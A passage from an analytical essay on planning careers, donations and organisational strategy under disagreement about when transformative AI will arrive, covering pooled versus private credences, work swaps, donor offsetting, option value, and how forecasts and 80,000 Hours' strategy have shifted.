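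Suppose that each supervisor makes room for three juniors who would otherwise find no place, and that becoming a supervisor takes five years. Allowing for the chance that transformative AI arrives first, someone who starts training as a supervisor will create an average of 2.4 junior places on Ord's forecast and 1.4 on Kokotajlo's. A beginner who takes an existing junior place creates none, and mostly displaces another beginner who is nearly as good. Training to be a supervisor therefore looks undervalued on either forecast, although experienced managers from other fields could meet some of the need for supervisors sooner.

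## When people hold different credences about the date

With equal leverage, the proportional rule puts about 20% of a community on early-arrival work under Ord's forecast and 55% under Kokotajlo's. A real community contains people who believe each of these forecasts, so its members have to decide whose probabilities to act on.

### Private and pooled credences

A researcher might study the evidence, conclude that early arrival is 80% likely, and then learn that equally well-informed people mostly say 30%. In *Independent impressions*, Aird (2021) calls the 80% her independent impression. It can reflect other people's reasons, as far as she knows them, but not the mere fact that they disagree. Her all-things-considered belief takes that fact into account too, and might be 45%. For arrival dates, these are her *private credence* and her *pooled credence*.

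Aird is willing to report either his own view or the pooled view, as long as he says which it is, but he bases his decisions on the pooled one. For example, he finds it plausible that humanity is more likely to end up in a permanent dystopia than to go extinct. Few people who have studied such risks seem to agree, so he gives the idea less weight when he chooses his research.

The main argument for acting on the pooled view is that pooling reduces individual errors. Suppose each forecaster's probability is typically wrong by 20 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the average of four forecasts is typically wrong by only 10. If half the variance in the errors comes from something the forecasters share, such as having read the same papers, the average of four is wrong by about 16, and adding more forecasters can't bring the error below 14.

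Pooling also goes wrong when people report credences they have already pooled. Suppose three forecasters privately think early arrival is 80%, 20% and 20% likely, for an average of 40%. The first announces 80%. The second averages this with his own 20% and announces 50%. The third averages both announcements with her own 20% and also gets 50%. The last two appear to agree on 50%, but only because the first forecaster's opinion got half the weight instead of a third. Greenblatt says he usually avoids this by stating probabilities close to his private view, and that his pooled distribution is slightly wider and has a later median.

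Some readers of *Independent impressions* doubted that anyone could keep the two credences separate for long. One suggested that people who contribute mainly by sharing opinions should concentrate on direct evidence and largely ignore what others believe. Their credences would then be less useful for their own decisions but more useful to everyone who pools them.

### Whether to act on the pooled view

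Another reader argued that people should often act on their private credences, partly because this spreads them over different kinds of work. Suppose that half of 100 equally skilled people share Kokotajlo's 55% credence in arrival within five years, and the other half share Ord's 20%. If they all act on their private credences, 50 choose early-arrival work. If they all act on the average, 37.5%, without considering what the others will choose, all 100 choose late-arrival work.

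Aird replied that people who pool their credences can still track the remaining uncertainty and spread their work to match it. In this community, about 38 people would then do early-arrival work, which is better than either 50 or none. But another reader pointed out that they can do this only if they know how effort is currently divided.

Acting on private credences doesn't reliably divide effort well either. If all 100 people thought early arrival was 55% likely, they would all choose early-arrival work and leave nobody to prepare for the other 45%. The number who choose each kind of work depends on how many people are above 50%, not on how far above it they are. The method works best when people are each confident and disagree with one another, but most well-known forecasters have broad distributions over the arrival date.

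The same reader also argues that people understand their own views in more detail than the views they defer to. Someone who adopts another forecaster's late date might start a ten-year programme to train government officials, and then learn that the forecaster expects a late date only because he expects governments to regulate AI within two years, in which case the officials are needed now. She could have avoided the mistake by asking for the forecaster's reasons as well as the date.

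The reader still recommended deferring when there is an incentive to, for instance when someone can get a job doing work that others value more than she does. A funded job suggests that someone who can see how effort is divided thinks there is a shortage. It is weaker evidence about the arrival date, since the employer may have taken the date from the same few forecasters as everyone else.

Aird's own main objection to acting on private credences was that people differ much more in their skills than in what their donations can buy. If everyone prepares for the date they find most likely, many will do work that somebody else could do better.

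### Swapping work

Suppose Ana thinks early arrival is 80% likely and Ben thinks it is 20% likely. Ana produces 2 units in early-arrival work and 5 in late-arrival work, while Ben produces 5 and 2. If each acts alone, Ana chooses early-arrival work, because 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 is more than 0.2 × 5 = 1. Ben chooses late-arrival work for the same reason.

| Ana's work | Ben's work | Early output | Late output | Value on Ana's credence | Value on Ben's credence |
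|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Late | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Late | Early | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Early | Early | 7 | 0 | 5.6 | 1.4 |
| Late | Late | 0 | 7 | 1.4 | 5.6 |

If they swap, each scenario gets 5 units instead of 2. Because the swap produces more whichever date turns out to be right, both are better off by their own credences or any others. They can agree to it without first settling their disagreement about the date.

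They could also reach this result by pooling their credences. If both put 50% on early arrival, Ana's late-arrival work is worth 2.5 and her early-arrival work 1, so she would choose late-arrival work without any deal, and Ben would choose early-arrival work. Ana's credence in early arrival only has to fall below 71% (5/7) for her to switch. A swap is useful when she has heard Ben's arguments and her credence is still 80%.

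The last two rows of the table show why the agreement is hard to keep. If Ben has moved to early-arrival work, Ana can raise the value, judged by her own credence, from 5 to 5.6 by going back to early-arrival work herself. If Ben hasn't moved, the value by her credence is 2 if she stays in early-arrival work and 1.4 if she leaves it. The same is true for Ben, with the two kinds of work swapped. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each person does better by breaking the agreement whatever the other does, but both do worse if both break it than if both keep it.

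Diminishing returns can remove the temptation. If returns are logarithmic and nobody else is working on either date, Ana won't go back, because that would leave nobody working on late arrival. The temptation reappears once other people have put a little over 4 units into each date. A pair in a large field therefore needs more trust than a pair working alone.

### Moral trade

The swap closely resembles the trades Ord describes in *Moral Trade* (2015). In his first example, Victoria is a vegetarian who worries about animal suffering, and Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight global poverty. She agrees to give 1% of her income to his cause if he stops eating meat. Each makes a small sacrifice for something the other considers very important, and both think the world is better for it.

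Ord defines moral trade as trade made possible by differences in moral views. Ana and Ben may have the same moral views and disagree only about a date, so their swap is not strictly a moral trade. Ord notes that differences in belief can also give people a reason to trade, as when two investors disagree about what a share will be worth. Aird describes a similar swap and calls it roughly analogous to moral trade.

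Ord also has a solution for people who can achieve more together but disagree about which project to join. Suppose two researchers with Ana's and Ben's credences would each produce 3 units alone, for the date each thinks likelier, or 10 units together for a single date. On Ana's credence, working separately is worth 3, working together on early arrival is worth 8, and working together on late arrival is worth 2. Ben's last two values are reversed, so each would refuse to join the other's project. But tossing a coin to choose the project has an expected value of 5 for both. Any lottery that gives the early project a chance between 1/6 and 5/6 is better for both than working separately.

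If the choice comes up repeatedly, they can take turns. The one whose project they choose could also compensate the other, for example by donating to a charity that prepares for the other date.

### Why such swaps are rare

Ana has to find a partner with the opposite beliefs and skills, and there may be few such people. Someone who has expected early arrival for years has probably trained for early-arrival work. Good partners are more likely to be people whose credences have changed recently, since they still have the skills they built for their old forecast.

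They then have to trust each other, which Ord considers the main practical obstacle to moral trade. The first of the two problems he identifies is *factual trust*, or confidence that the other person is keeping the agreement. Ben can show a finished safety test within months, but Ana may have nothing to show for years, so she could drift back to early-arrival work without his noticing. They could agree to one year at a time, or each deposit money that they lose if they leave early. Ord also points out that people keep agreements more readily when they expect many more rounds of cooperation. Someone who thinks transformative AI is close will expect fewer rounds.

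*Counterfactual trust* is confidence that the other person would not have done the same thing anyway. If Ana was going to move to late-arrival work anyway, then by Ben's own credence he does better by staying in late-arrival work too (5.6) than by leaving it (5). No contract can establish what Ana would otherwise have done, and she may not know herself. Ord thinks this problem is smallest between friends and over periods of about a year, which is much shorter than a career.

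Many strangers have traded with each other when the trades were short and simple. In the American presidential elections of 2000 and 2004, websites matched supporters of a minor candidate in closely contested states with people elsewhere who would vote for that candidate in exchange. Thousands of people could post offers, and each had to keep a promise for only one day.

Motivation is another obstacle, because people often work better on something they believe in. Ana and Ben would still gain from their swap after losing much of their motivation, as long as each kept more than 40% of their normal output. If they had produced 4 units instead of 2 in the work each believed in, they would have to keep more than 80%. Most people's skills are probably not as lopsided as Ana's and Ben's, so ordinary boredom could cancel the gain.

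Employment makes some of these exchanges possible without any direct agreement. Ord notes that a charity's donors pay its staff to do good that the staff would not otherwise have done. An organisation that expects early arrival can hire Ben, who can donate part of his salary to late-arrival work, and neither of them has to find Ana. But 80,000 Hours points out that managers find it hard to supervise complicated work such as research, so even small differences in aims can lead an employee to do something quite different from what the employer wanted. Ben would therefore suit a well-defined testing job better than one in which he chooses his own research questions.

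### Donors who offset each other

Donors who disagree about the date have less to gain from a swap, because a dollar buys the same work whoever gives it. Suppose two donors have $1 million each and returns are logarithmic. One thinks early arrival is 80% likely, and the other thinks it is 20% likely. Under the proportional rule, the first would want $1.6 million of their combined $2 million to go to early-arrival work, and the second would want $0.4 million.

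If each donor divides their own money in the proportions they favour, each scenario gets $1 million. The first donor then moves her $0.2 million for late-arrival work to early-arrival work, where by her credence it would do more good. The second, by his credence, moves $0.2 million the other way. Each donor now funds only one scenario, but each scenario still gets $1 million, and neither donor can improve on this alone.

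Suppose the first donor has $1.8 million and the second has $0.2 million. The second donor puts all his money into late-arrival work. The first still wants the totals to be $1.6 million for early-arrival work and $0.4 million for late-arrival work, so she adds $0.2 million to late-arrival work and puts the rest into early-arrival work. If he gave his money to early-arrival work instead, she would put $1.4 million there and $0.4 million into late-arrival work, so the totals are the same however he divides his money between the two.

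If the larger donor ignored his gift, it would raise late-arrival funding from $0.36 million to $0.56 million. Because she adjusts her own giving in response, it raises late-arrival funding to only $0.40 million and early-arrival funding from $1.44 million to $1.60 million, just as if he had given her the money. On his credence and with logarithmic returns, his gift is worth less than a third of what it would be if she ignored it.

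| Share of the money held by the donor who expects early arrival | Early share if each donor acts alone | Early share if both act on the average credence, weighted by money |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 26% |
| 30% | 30% | 38% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 70% | 62% |
| 90% | 80% | 74% |

When donors act alone, the richer one has more influence than a money-weighted average would give. A donor with more than 80% of the money gets exactly the division she wants. But moving from the second column to the third would help one donor only at the other's expense, so the richer donor has no reason to agree to it unless she thinks the poorer one may be right about the date. The donors can still advise each other if one has spent years assessing early-arrival projects and the other has studied late-arrival projects.

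Real donors do not track one another this closely, but they often partly offset one another's gifts. When one donor fills a charity's funding gap, its other supporters are freed to give elsewhere. *Counterfactual Trust*, an essay on Jeff Kaufman's blog, warns that this could be quite bad if people with very different views support the same charity. A donor who expects transformative AI to arrive late should be careful about funding a general AI safety group whose other backers would use the money they save to prepare for its arrival in 2028.

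### Funders who expect different dates

Funders can also divide the years between them. Trammell (2021), in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, analyses two funders of the same cause, one more patient than the other. He builds on a 1986 result by Bergstrom, Blume and Varian that even people with fairly similar preferences tend to fund almost entirely different projects. He treats spending at each date as a separate project. In his simplest model, the impatient funder pays for everything up to some date and the patient funder pays for everything after it, even if they differ only slightly in patience.

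As in the single-funder formula, a higher yearly chance of transformative AI has the same effect as greater impatience. Suppose two funders have equal budgets and logarithmic returns, but one expects a 17% yearly chance of arrival (a median of four years) and the other expects 6% (a median of twelve years). If they fix their plans at the same time, the funder who expects earlier arrival pays for the first eight years and the other pays after that.

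If the two funders can watch each other and adjust, the first has an advantage because it can spend quickly, knowing that the second will have to take over when the first runs out of money. The first then spends everything in about 5.4 years, and total yearly spending falls by almost half when the second takes over. Both would prefer a smoother handover. Trammell proves that they can sustain any schedule they both prefer to this one, provided each can see what the other spends and goes back to acting alone if the other breaks the agreement.

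The second funder can offset the first only if something limits how fast the first can spend. Suppose the first funder cannot spend more than 17% of its remaining money a year, perhaps because most of its income arrives later and it cannot borrow. If the second funder has more than two-thirds of the money, it can spend less at the start and keep total spending on the schedule it would have chosen for the combined budget. Without such a limit, the first funder can spend its money before the second can respond, and grants cannot be recovered once charities have spent them.

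A minimum payout can do great harm to a small patient funder, which would otherwise spend nothing until the others had finished spending. Trammell finds that as the funder's share of the money approaches zero, a minimum at least as high as the rate it would choose if it were the only funder is almost as bad for it as losing its whole budget. With these forecasts, that rate is about 6% a year, slightly above the 5% that American foundations must pay out.

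Differences in forecasts are only partly like differences in patience, because funders should revise their forecasts as the years pass. Someone who began by giving the two forecasts equal weight should give the earlier one only 28% after eight years without transformative AI. A funder that expected early arrival would therefore have reason to change its mind, unlike Trammell's impatient funder, but by then it would have no money left.

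### When to give way

People who can't arrange a swap can still choose work that others value highly. 80,000 Hours gives an example of a person with two options.

| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Her own estimate | 10 units | 11 units |
| Others' estimate | 30 units | 10 units |

By her own estimate she should choose B, but 80,000 Hours argues that A is often better. The others' opinion is evidence that she has underrated A. If she hasn't, they still estimate that they gain 20 units from her choosing it, and she loses only 1, so they could easily offer her something in return. 80,000 Hours suggests that it is usually better to choose A without bargaining and rely on the goodwill this creates.

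A disagreement about the arrival date could produce exactly these numbers. Suppose she gives early arrival 80% and the others give it 20%. Option A might be worth 3.3 units under early arrival and 36.7 under late arrival, while option B might be worth 11.3 and 9.7. She should then switch to A if her credence in early arrival falls below 77%, which happens if she gives the others' view only about 5% of the weight. But if arrival does come early, A is worth less than a third as much as B. She expects to lose little by compromising mainly because she accepts that she could be wrong, whereas someone who gave early arrival 99% would expect to lose nearly 8 units.

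The case for giving way is stronger when an action could do serious harm. Suppose ten people each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly concluding that transformative AI is so close that they must publish a dangerous finding. If any of them can publish it alone, there is a 65% chance that somebody will. If they follow a majority vote, the chance is below one in a thousand. 80,000 Hours recommends going with the median view on risky actions. Voting helps less if everyone relies on the same mistaken argument, since the majority may then be wrong too.

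This deference can hide real disagreement. Everyone in one community might privately think early arrival is 50% likely, while in another, half the members think it is 80% likely and half think it is 20% likely. If everyone reports a pooled credence, both communities will report 50%, but the second has opportunities for swaps and probably has evidence that only some of its members have seen. People who believe that everyone already agrees also have less reason to look for that evidence. Kokotajlo and Lifland's failure to converge may worry their team, but readers can at least learn from it that the question is still open.

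Someone who takes option A as a compromise can create the same false impression, because others may count her as expecting late arrival. She can prevent this by telling them her private credence is still 80%. A survey could do the same for a whole community by asking for each person's private credence, their pooled credence and the date their current work is aimed at. The answers would also help people like Ana and Ben find each other.

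## Keeping the ability to change course

People who disagree about the arrival date today may all change their minds within a year. Someone who can't choose between early-arrival and late-arrival work might therefore wait until she knows more. Waiting has *option value*, the extra value of a plan that leaves her free to choose later, but she loses the work she would have done in the meantime.

### What waiting is worth

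Suppose early and late arrival are equally likely, and she has two plans.

| Plan | Value if arrival is early | Value if arrival is late | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early plan | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| Late plan | 0 | 12 | 6 |
| The right plan each time | 10 | 12 | 11 |

If someone told her the date today, she could expect 11 units instead of 6. Suppose she has to wait for the news, and waiting costs a fifth of the payoff. She can then expect 0.8 × 11 = 8.8 units if she learns the date in time, and 0.8 × 6 = 4.8 if she doesn't. If q is her chance of learning in time, waiting is worth

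4.8 + 4q

This is more than 6 if q is above 30%. She doesn't need certainty, since waiting for a forecast that picks the right date 65% of the time would also break even.

Waiting is much less attractive to someone who already thinks early or late arrival is much more likely. For someone with Ord's 20% credence in early arrival, the late plan is worth 9.6 units, and waiting is worth at most 9.3, even if she is sure to learn the date. For someone with Kokotajlo's 55%, waiting is better if q is above 36%. In this example, nobody whose credence in early arrival is below 23% or above 79% should wait.

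In this example, choosing the path with more branches lowers the payoff by a fifth, so it is worthwhile only if she finds out in time which branch to take. A reader of Ord's essay for Forethought drew a more general lesson from work by the AI researcher Alexander Turner, that under uncertainty it is always good to choose the path with the most branches. This would be true if keeping more branches open never lowered the payoff.

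Ord thinks she probably won't, since he expects the uncertainty to last until events are under way. In the example, she would then learn of an early arrival too late to start the early plan, and would get nothing. If arrival is late, she would get 0.8 × 12 = 9.6 units, so her average would be 4.8. That is a fifth less than the late plan gives on average, so she should have started the late plan at once. Waiting would be worthwhile only if she could still achieve at least 2.4 units with a rushed response to early arrival, about a quarter of what the early plan would have given.

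A person may learn more about the arrival date without learning the date itself. When a reader asked whether another year of data would narrow the uncertainty about the Automated Coder milestone, the AI Futures Project replied that it should on average, but that the uncertainty could easily grow. The forecasters will probably become a little more confident if progress looks fast, but if it looks slow, the probability spreads over more distant years.

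Kokotajlo's distribution also implies that a person could wait more than two years and still face nearly even odds on whether transformative AI will arrive in the next four. If it hasn't arrived by the end of January 2029, and he learns nothing else, the chance of arrival in the next four years rises from 35% to 49%, with the other 51% spread over later decades.

### Flexible people and specialists

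A community can prepare for both dates without anyone waiting. Suppose two people face the choice above, and a second person on the same plan adds half as much as the first. If they take different plans, they can expect 12 units in total. Having one start the early plan while the other waits is worth 12.8 units if they learn the date in time and 10.8 if they don't. Having one person wait is therefore better only if the chance of learning the date in time is above 60%, twice the threshold for someone alone.

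80,000 Hours makes a related argument for specialising. Someone who thinks only about her own choices has a reason to keep her options open, so that she can take whatever opportunities others miss. If everyone does this, the community ends up with many consultants and people earning to give, and few experts. 80,000 Hours admits that it contributed to the problem by promoting "flexible career capital", which encouraged people to take prestigious general jobs. It now suggests specialising one or two steps further than one otherwise would, for example by spending several more years learning a skill.

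Its example is Greg Lewis, who trained in medicine. Someone with his background who thinks AI is the greater danger might consider retraining in machine learning. But the community also needs people who understand pandemics, and a doctor already has most of the background for that. Lewis chose to work on biological risks partly for this reason.

The argument is weaker where the community can hire a specialist when it needs one. 80,000 Hours thinks this is difficult in policy, where few experts share the community's aims and newcomers can take several years to become trusted and fully informed. Hiring is easier for skills that many people outside the community already have, such as accounting.

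The example of the researcher, the policy worker and the student helps show who should stay flexible. Suppose again that early and late arrival are equally likely, waiting reduces the payoff by a fifth, and work aimed at the wrong date is useless.

| Person | Output in early-arrival work | Output in late-arrival work | Chance of learning in time that justifies waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy worker | 3 | 3 | Above 25% |
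| Researcher | 6 | 4 | Above 37.5% |
| Student | 1 | 4 | None is high enough |

The policy worker has the most to gain from flexibility because he is equally good at both kinds of work. The student should commit to late-arrival work, since she could produce only 1 unit even if she learned that arrival is early. People who are much better at one kind of work should generally commit to it. So should anyone whose work takes years to produce results, because a field or an organisation can't be ready when the forecast changes if nobody has started building it.

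The student can commit to a plan that assumes transformative AI will arrive late and still be flexible about her field, because she will find out whether she is good at research or management long before anyone finds out when it will arrive. *The career and the community*, an older essay by someone who works in AI safety, argues that most people in effective altruism should spend their first few years building career capital in a wide range of industries. It says a couple of years on a career path should make it much clearer whether a person could reach the top. The essay also warns that communities push people into a few fashionable jobs, leaving nobody in the fields that later turn out to matter.

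This advice is compatible with that of 80,000 Hours if people explore first and specialise once they know what suits them. The essay's assumption that people do far more good later in their careers needs more care now, since it dates from a time when most people expected transformative AI to arrive later.

A skill keeps its value whether transformative AI arrives early or late if it would still be useful after the leading company, the main technique and the government had all changed. According to the essay, experience leading one team should transfer to most others, and PhDs teach people how to research more than they make them experts on a topic. Knowing how a ministry makes decisions should also last. Knowing the quirks of one AI model, or the staff of one minister, probably won't. Ord similarly advises people who take late arrival seriously to spend less time following the daily news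 about which company is ahead. But AI may also learn some of these transferable skills, and employers already expect it to learn routine experimental work.

### How far forecasts move in a year

The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists the median dates Kokotajlo and Lifland have given for the arrival of AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. According to the AI Futures Project, both medians moved earlier by a year and a half in April 2026, and the last row of the table subtracts that amount.

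| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 to January 2025 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July to August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Kokotajlo's median forecast moved later by almost three and a half years during 2025, if "2027" means the middle of that year. It then moved earlier by a year and a half in about three months. In August 2026, the group's timelines shortened slightly again, according to the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

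Some of these revisions followed events. In April 2026, after new models had continued the fast growth in the length of software tasks that AI can complete, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of that length's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 also impressed him so much that he cut the task length he thought an Automated Coder would need to handle from three years of work to one. Other revisions came from changes in the forecasters' methods. Lifland added two years to his median in July 2025, partly because the group had corrected errors in its model, and two more in November because of early results from a new model. Someone who waits for better forecasts is therefore partly waiting for forecasters to find their mistakes, which could move the date either way.

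The Metaculus median for a "general" AI system, by comparison, moved later by only seven months between February 2025 and October 2026. But Ord reproduces a chart from 80,000 Hours in which the site's average forecast had earlier fallen from about 50 years away to about five years away within a five-year period.

Forecasts can move even further during a long period of training. In 2018, Kokotajlo gave a 30% chance of human-level AI by 2040, which the group thinks may correspond to a median of about 2070. By the end of 2022, his median was 2027. On that estimate, his median moved more than four decades earlier in about the time it takes to complete a PhD.

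Treating a median arrival date as a deadline can lead a planner to reject the better project. Suppose that in January 2025 someone was considering a three-year project that would do three times as much good as the best quick alternative, provided it finished before transformative AI arrived. It would have finished in January 2028, after Kokotajlo's median, so the planner would have rejected it. But if the yearly chance of arrival was constant, the project had a 44% chance of finishing in time, and its expected value was 1.3 times that of the alternative. On the distribution Ord reported in March 2026, the chance was about 80% and the expected value was 2.4 times that of the alternative.

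Following every revision wastes effort too. In Levin's example, a two-year degree makes later work 40% more productive, so it breaks even if transformative AI is seven years away. A student who treated Lifland's median as the arrival date would have taken the job in April 2025, preferred the degree by July, and been almost indifferent in April 2026, when the median was a little over seven years away.

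If she had started the degree in July, she should have stayed. With nine months done and fifteen to go, she could expect 1.4 × 6 = 8.4 units from finishing and 7.25 from leaving. In general, the rest of the degree is worth doing if arrival is more than 3.5 times as far away as graduation, so she should have left only if Lifland's median had fallen to less than four and a half years away. Staying is correct here, though people sometimes call it a sunk-cost mistake, because the months she has finished reduce the time she still needs to spend to get the degree's benefit.

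### Plans for organisations

An organisation changes course more slowly than a person. If recruiting a researcher takes six months and training takes another year, a team planned in January 2025 would have started doing useful work in mid-2026. By then Kokotajlo's median forecast had moved three and a half years in one direction and at least a year and a half in the other. *The career and the community* gives a guess, which it calls very uninformed, that new graduates typically take between six months and two years to contribute more than they cost. An organisation with such delays needs to hire for work that will be useful under several forecasts, or keep experienced people who can move between projects.

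Reserves let an organisation respond to an urgent need before its next round of fundraising. Suppose a dollar does 1 unit of good if spent now, 2 units if held until an urgent need appears within the year, and 0.8 units if held for the year and no such need appears. Holding the dollar is better as long as the chance of an urgent need is above one in six. 80,000 Hours points out that charities also need larger reserves when donors wait for one another to give first.

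An organisation with separate teams for separate dates loses less time when it changes plans. Suppose moving someone to a different kind of work takes up three months of that person's time. An organisation of 12 that moved everyone to late-arrival work in 2025 and back again in early 2026 would have lost six of the 15 person-years it had over those fifteen months. One with a team for each date could have moved two people each time and lost one person-year. The two teams would also have kept their expertise. A very small group can't do this, because a team of two may be too small to be useful. It would usually do better to choose one date and leave the other to somebody else.

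An organisation can also decide in advance what would make it change its plans. The safety researcher's two projects, for example, were equally good at a 40% credence in early arrival. If he loses 1.5 units of good by changing projects, he should move from the slow programme to testing only when his credence rises above 50%, and move back only when it falls below 30%. If he switched every time his credence crossed 40%, he would waste effort.

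Conditions for changing a plan are most useful to fix in advance when people would otherwise explain away bad news. They work best if outsiders can check them and if they cover surprises in both directions. They shouldn't depend on one forecaster's median, which may change because of a spreadsheet error. Replying to a critic of 80,000 Hours' strategy, Koehler described staying open to changing plans while pursuing current ones with enough focus as a central challenge for effective altruism. Fixed conditions help because staff can stop reconsidering the plan until a condition is met.

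### 80,000 Hours' turn towards AI

80,000 Hours had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, but for years it also advised people on many others. In 2025 it decided to concentrate on AI. Its *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) gives three main reasons. AGI might plausibly arrive within a few years, much sooner than most of its staff had expected five years earlier. There was still a chance to influence it before laws and norms were set. And the organization thought it was well placed to help more people use that chance, but didn't yet have enough writers and researchers to cover AI safety properly.

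The organisation gave up most new work on other subjects. It said it would do little or no research into careers outside AI and less to build the effective altruism community, and acknowledged that these areas would become more neglected as a result. It kept work that took few resources to maintain, so old articles stayed online and the job board still listed other jobs, though with a higher bar. It also went ahead with a general career guide that was nearly finished and had a publisher, much as the student with fifteen months left should finish her degree.

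Readers objected to several parts of the decision when 80,000 Hours (2025) posted it on the EA Forum. One would have preferred a new sister organisation for AI, while a smaller version of the old service kept the old name, because no new project could quickly replace the trust, recognition and search rankings that the existing site had built over thirteen years. This reader also argued that if AI is only five years away, experts on nuclear weapons and pandemics need to do their best work now, whether or not they accept that forecast. The staff replied that they had considered a separate website and might still build one, but their main decision was how to use the people and the site they already had, and that site didn't convey how urgent they thought AI was.

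Another critic, who worked on AI full time, thought that central organisations shouldn't commit everything to one cause when the community is so unsure which is best. Some readers complained that the announcement hardly discussed the harm the change might do. Chana Messinger, who had recently joined 80,000 Hours, agreed that the post alone didn't fully make the case. She listed ways the decision could be a mistake: it might put off part of the audience, rest on a wrong estimate of the risk, or damage the community that future work depends on. But she wanted organisations to act on what they believe, and was reassured that 80,000 Hours had discussed the change for more than a year. A colleague who had reviewed the announcement wished she had done more to show that the staff knew the drawbacks. *80,000 Hours pivots to AI and how EA should handle community*, by a newcomer to the movement, accepted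 that the change might be justified but objected that the community had too little say in it.

The strongest criticism of the decision is that it would be hard to reverse fully. 80,000 Hours could start publishing articles on other causes again within months, but it would need much longer to win back readers who had come to see it as an AI organisation, or to rebuild its knowledge of other fields. A sister organisation would have made it easier to return to other causes, but it would also have divided a staff that already felt too small to cover AI well. How much the ability to return matters depends on whether other groups fill the gap, and 80,000 Hours named several that might, including Probably Good and Animal Advocacy Careers.

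80,000 Hours called the decision a bet and said it would need fairly strong reasons to change course again. It planned to identify signs that the strategy was failing. The forum user untanglerfish asked it to publish specific conditions for returning to its old focus, such as AI investment falling below a stated amount or models failing a chosen benchmark by 2030. Public conditions would have reassured people who work on other causes. But models can pass a benchmark without being close to transforming the world, so an organisation that used only that test might never return to its old focus.

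80,000 Hours has since changed its forecast but kept its strategy. Its page referred to "AGI by 2030" until January 2026. The wording is now "within the next decade", with a note that 80,000 Hours considers 2030–2035 more likely than the years before 2030. Under a rule that tied the strategy to AGI arriving by 2030, staff might have returned to their old work just before the AI Futures Project moved its median forecasts earlier by a year and a half. Keeping the strategy was reasonable because the stated reasons for it apply nearly as well to arrival in 2033 as in 2029. Those reasons would be much weaker if progress stalled for decades, so that is the case in which 80,000 Hours most needs a condition, set in advance, for changing its strategy.

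### The scenario that kept its date

The AI Futures Project faced a smaller version of the same problem with *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo's median moved from 2027 to 2028 in February 2025, about two months before publication. A co-author explained in a comment on Ord's essay that rewriting the nearly final draft would have taken a lot of work, and that the other authors still found 2027 plausible. A reader replied that a date in 2028–2030 would have kept the scenario relevant for longer and been less likely to discredit its authors.

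Moving the story by one year wouldn't have kept it up to date for long, since Kokotajlo's median was the end of 2029 by August. The team instead made changes that took less work. It added a paragraph about its uncertainty to the foreword, and after newspapers had attributed Lifland's forecast to Kokotajlo, it changed the default settings on its website to Kokotajlo's. It also began planning to revise its forecasts every quarter. The second quarterly update, due in the spring or early summer, came out in August because the team was busy finishing another scenario and improving its model. An organisation that wants to review its plans regularly has to set aside staff time to do so, or the reviews will be delayed whenever the work they are meant to guide becomes urgent.
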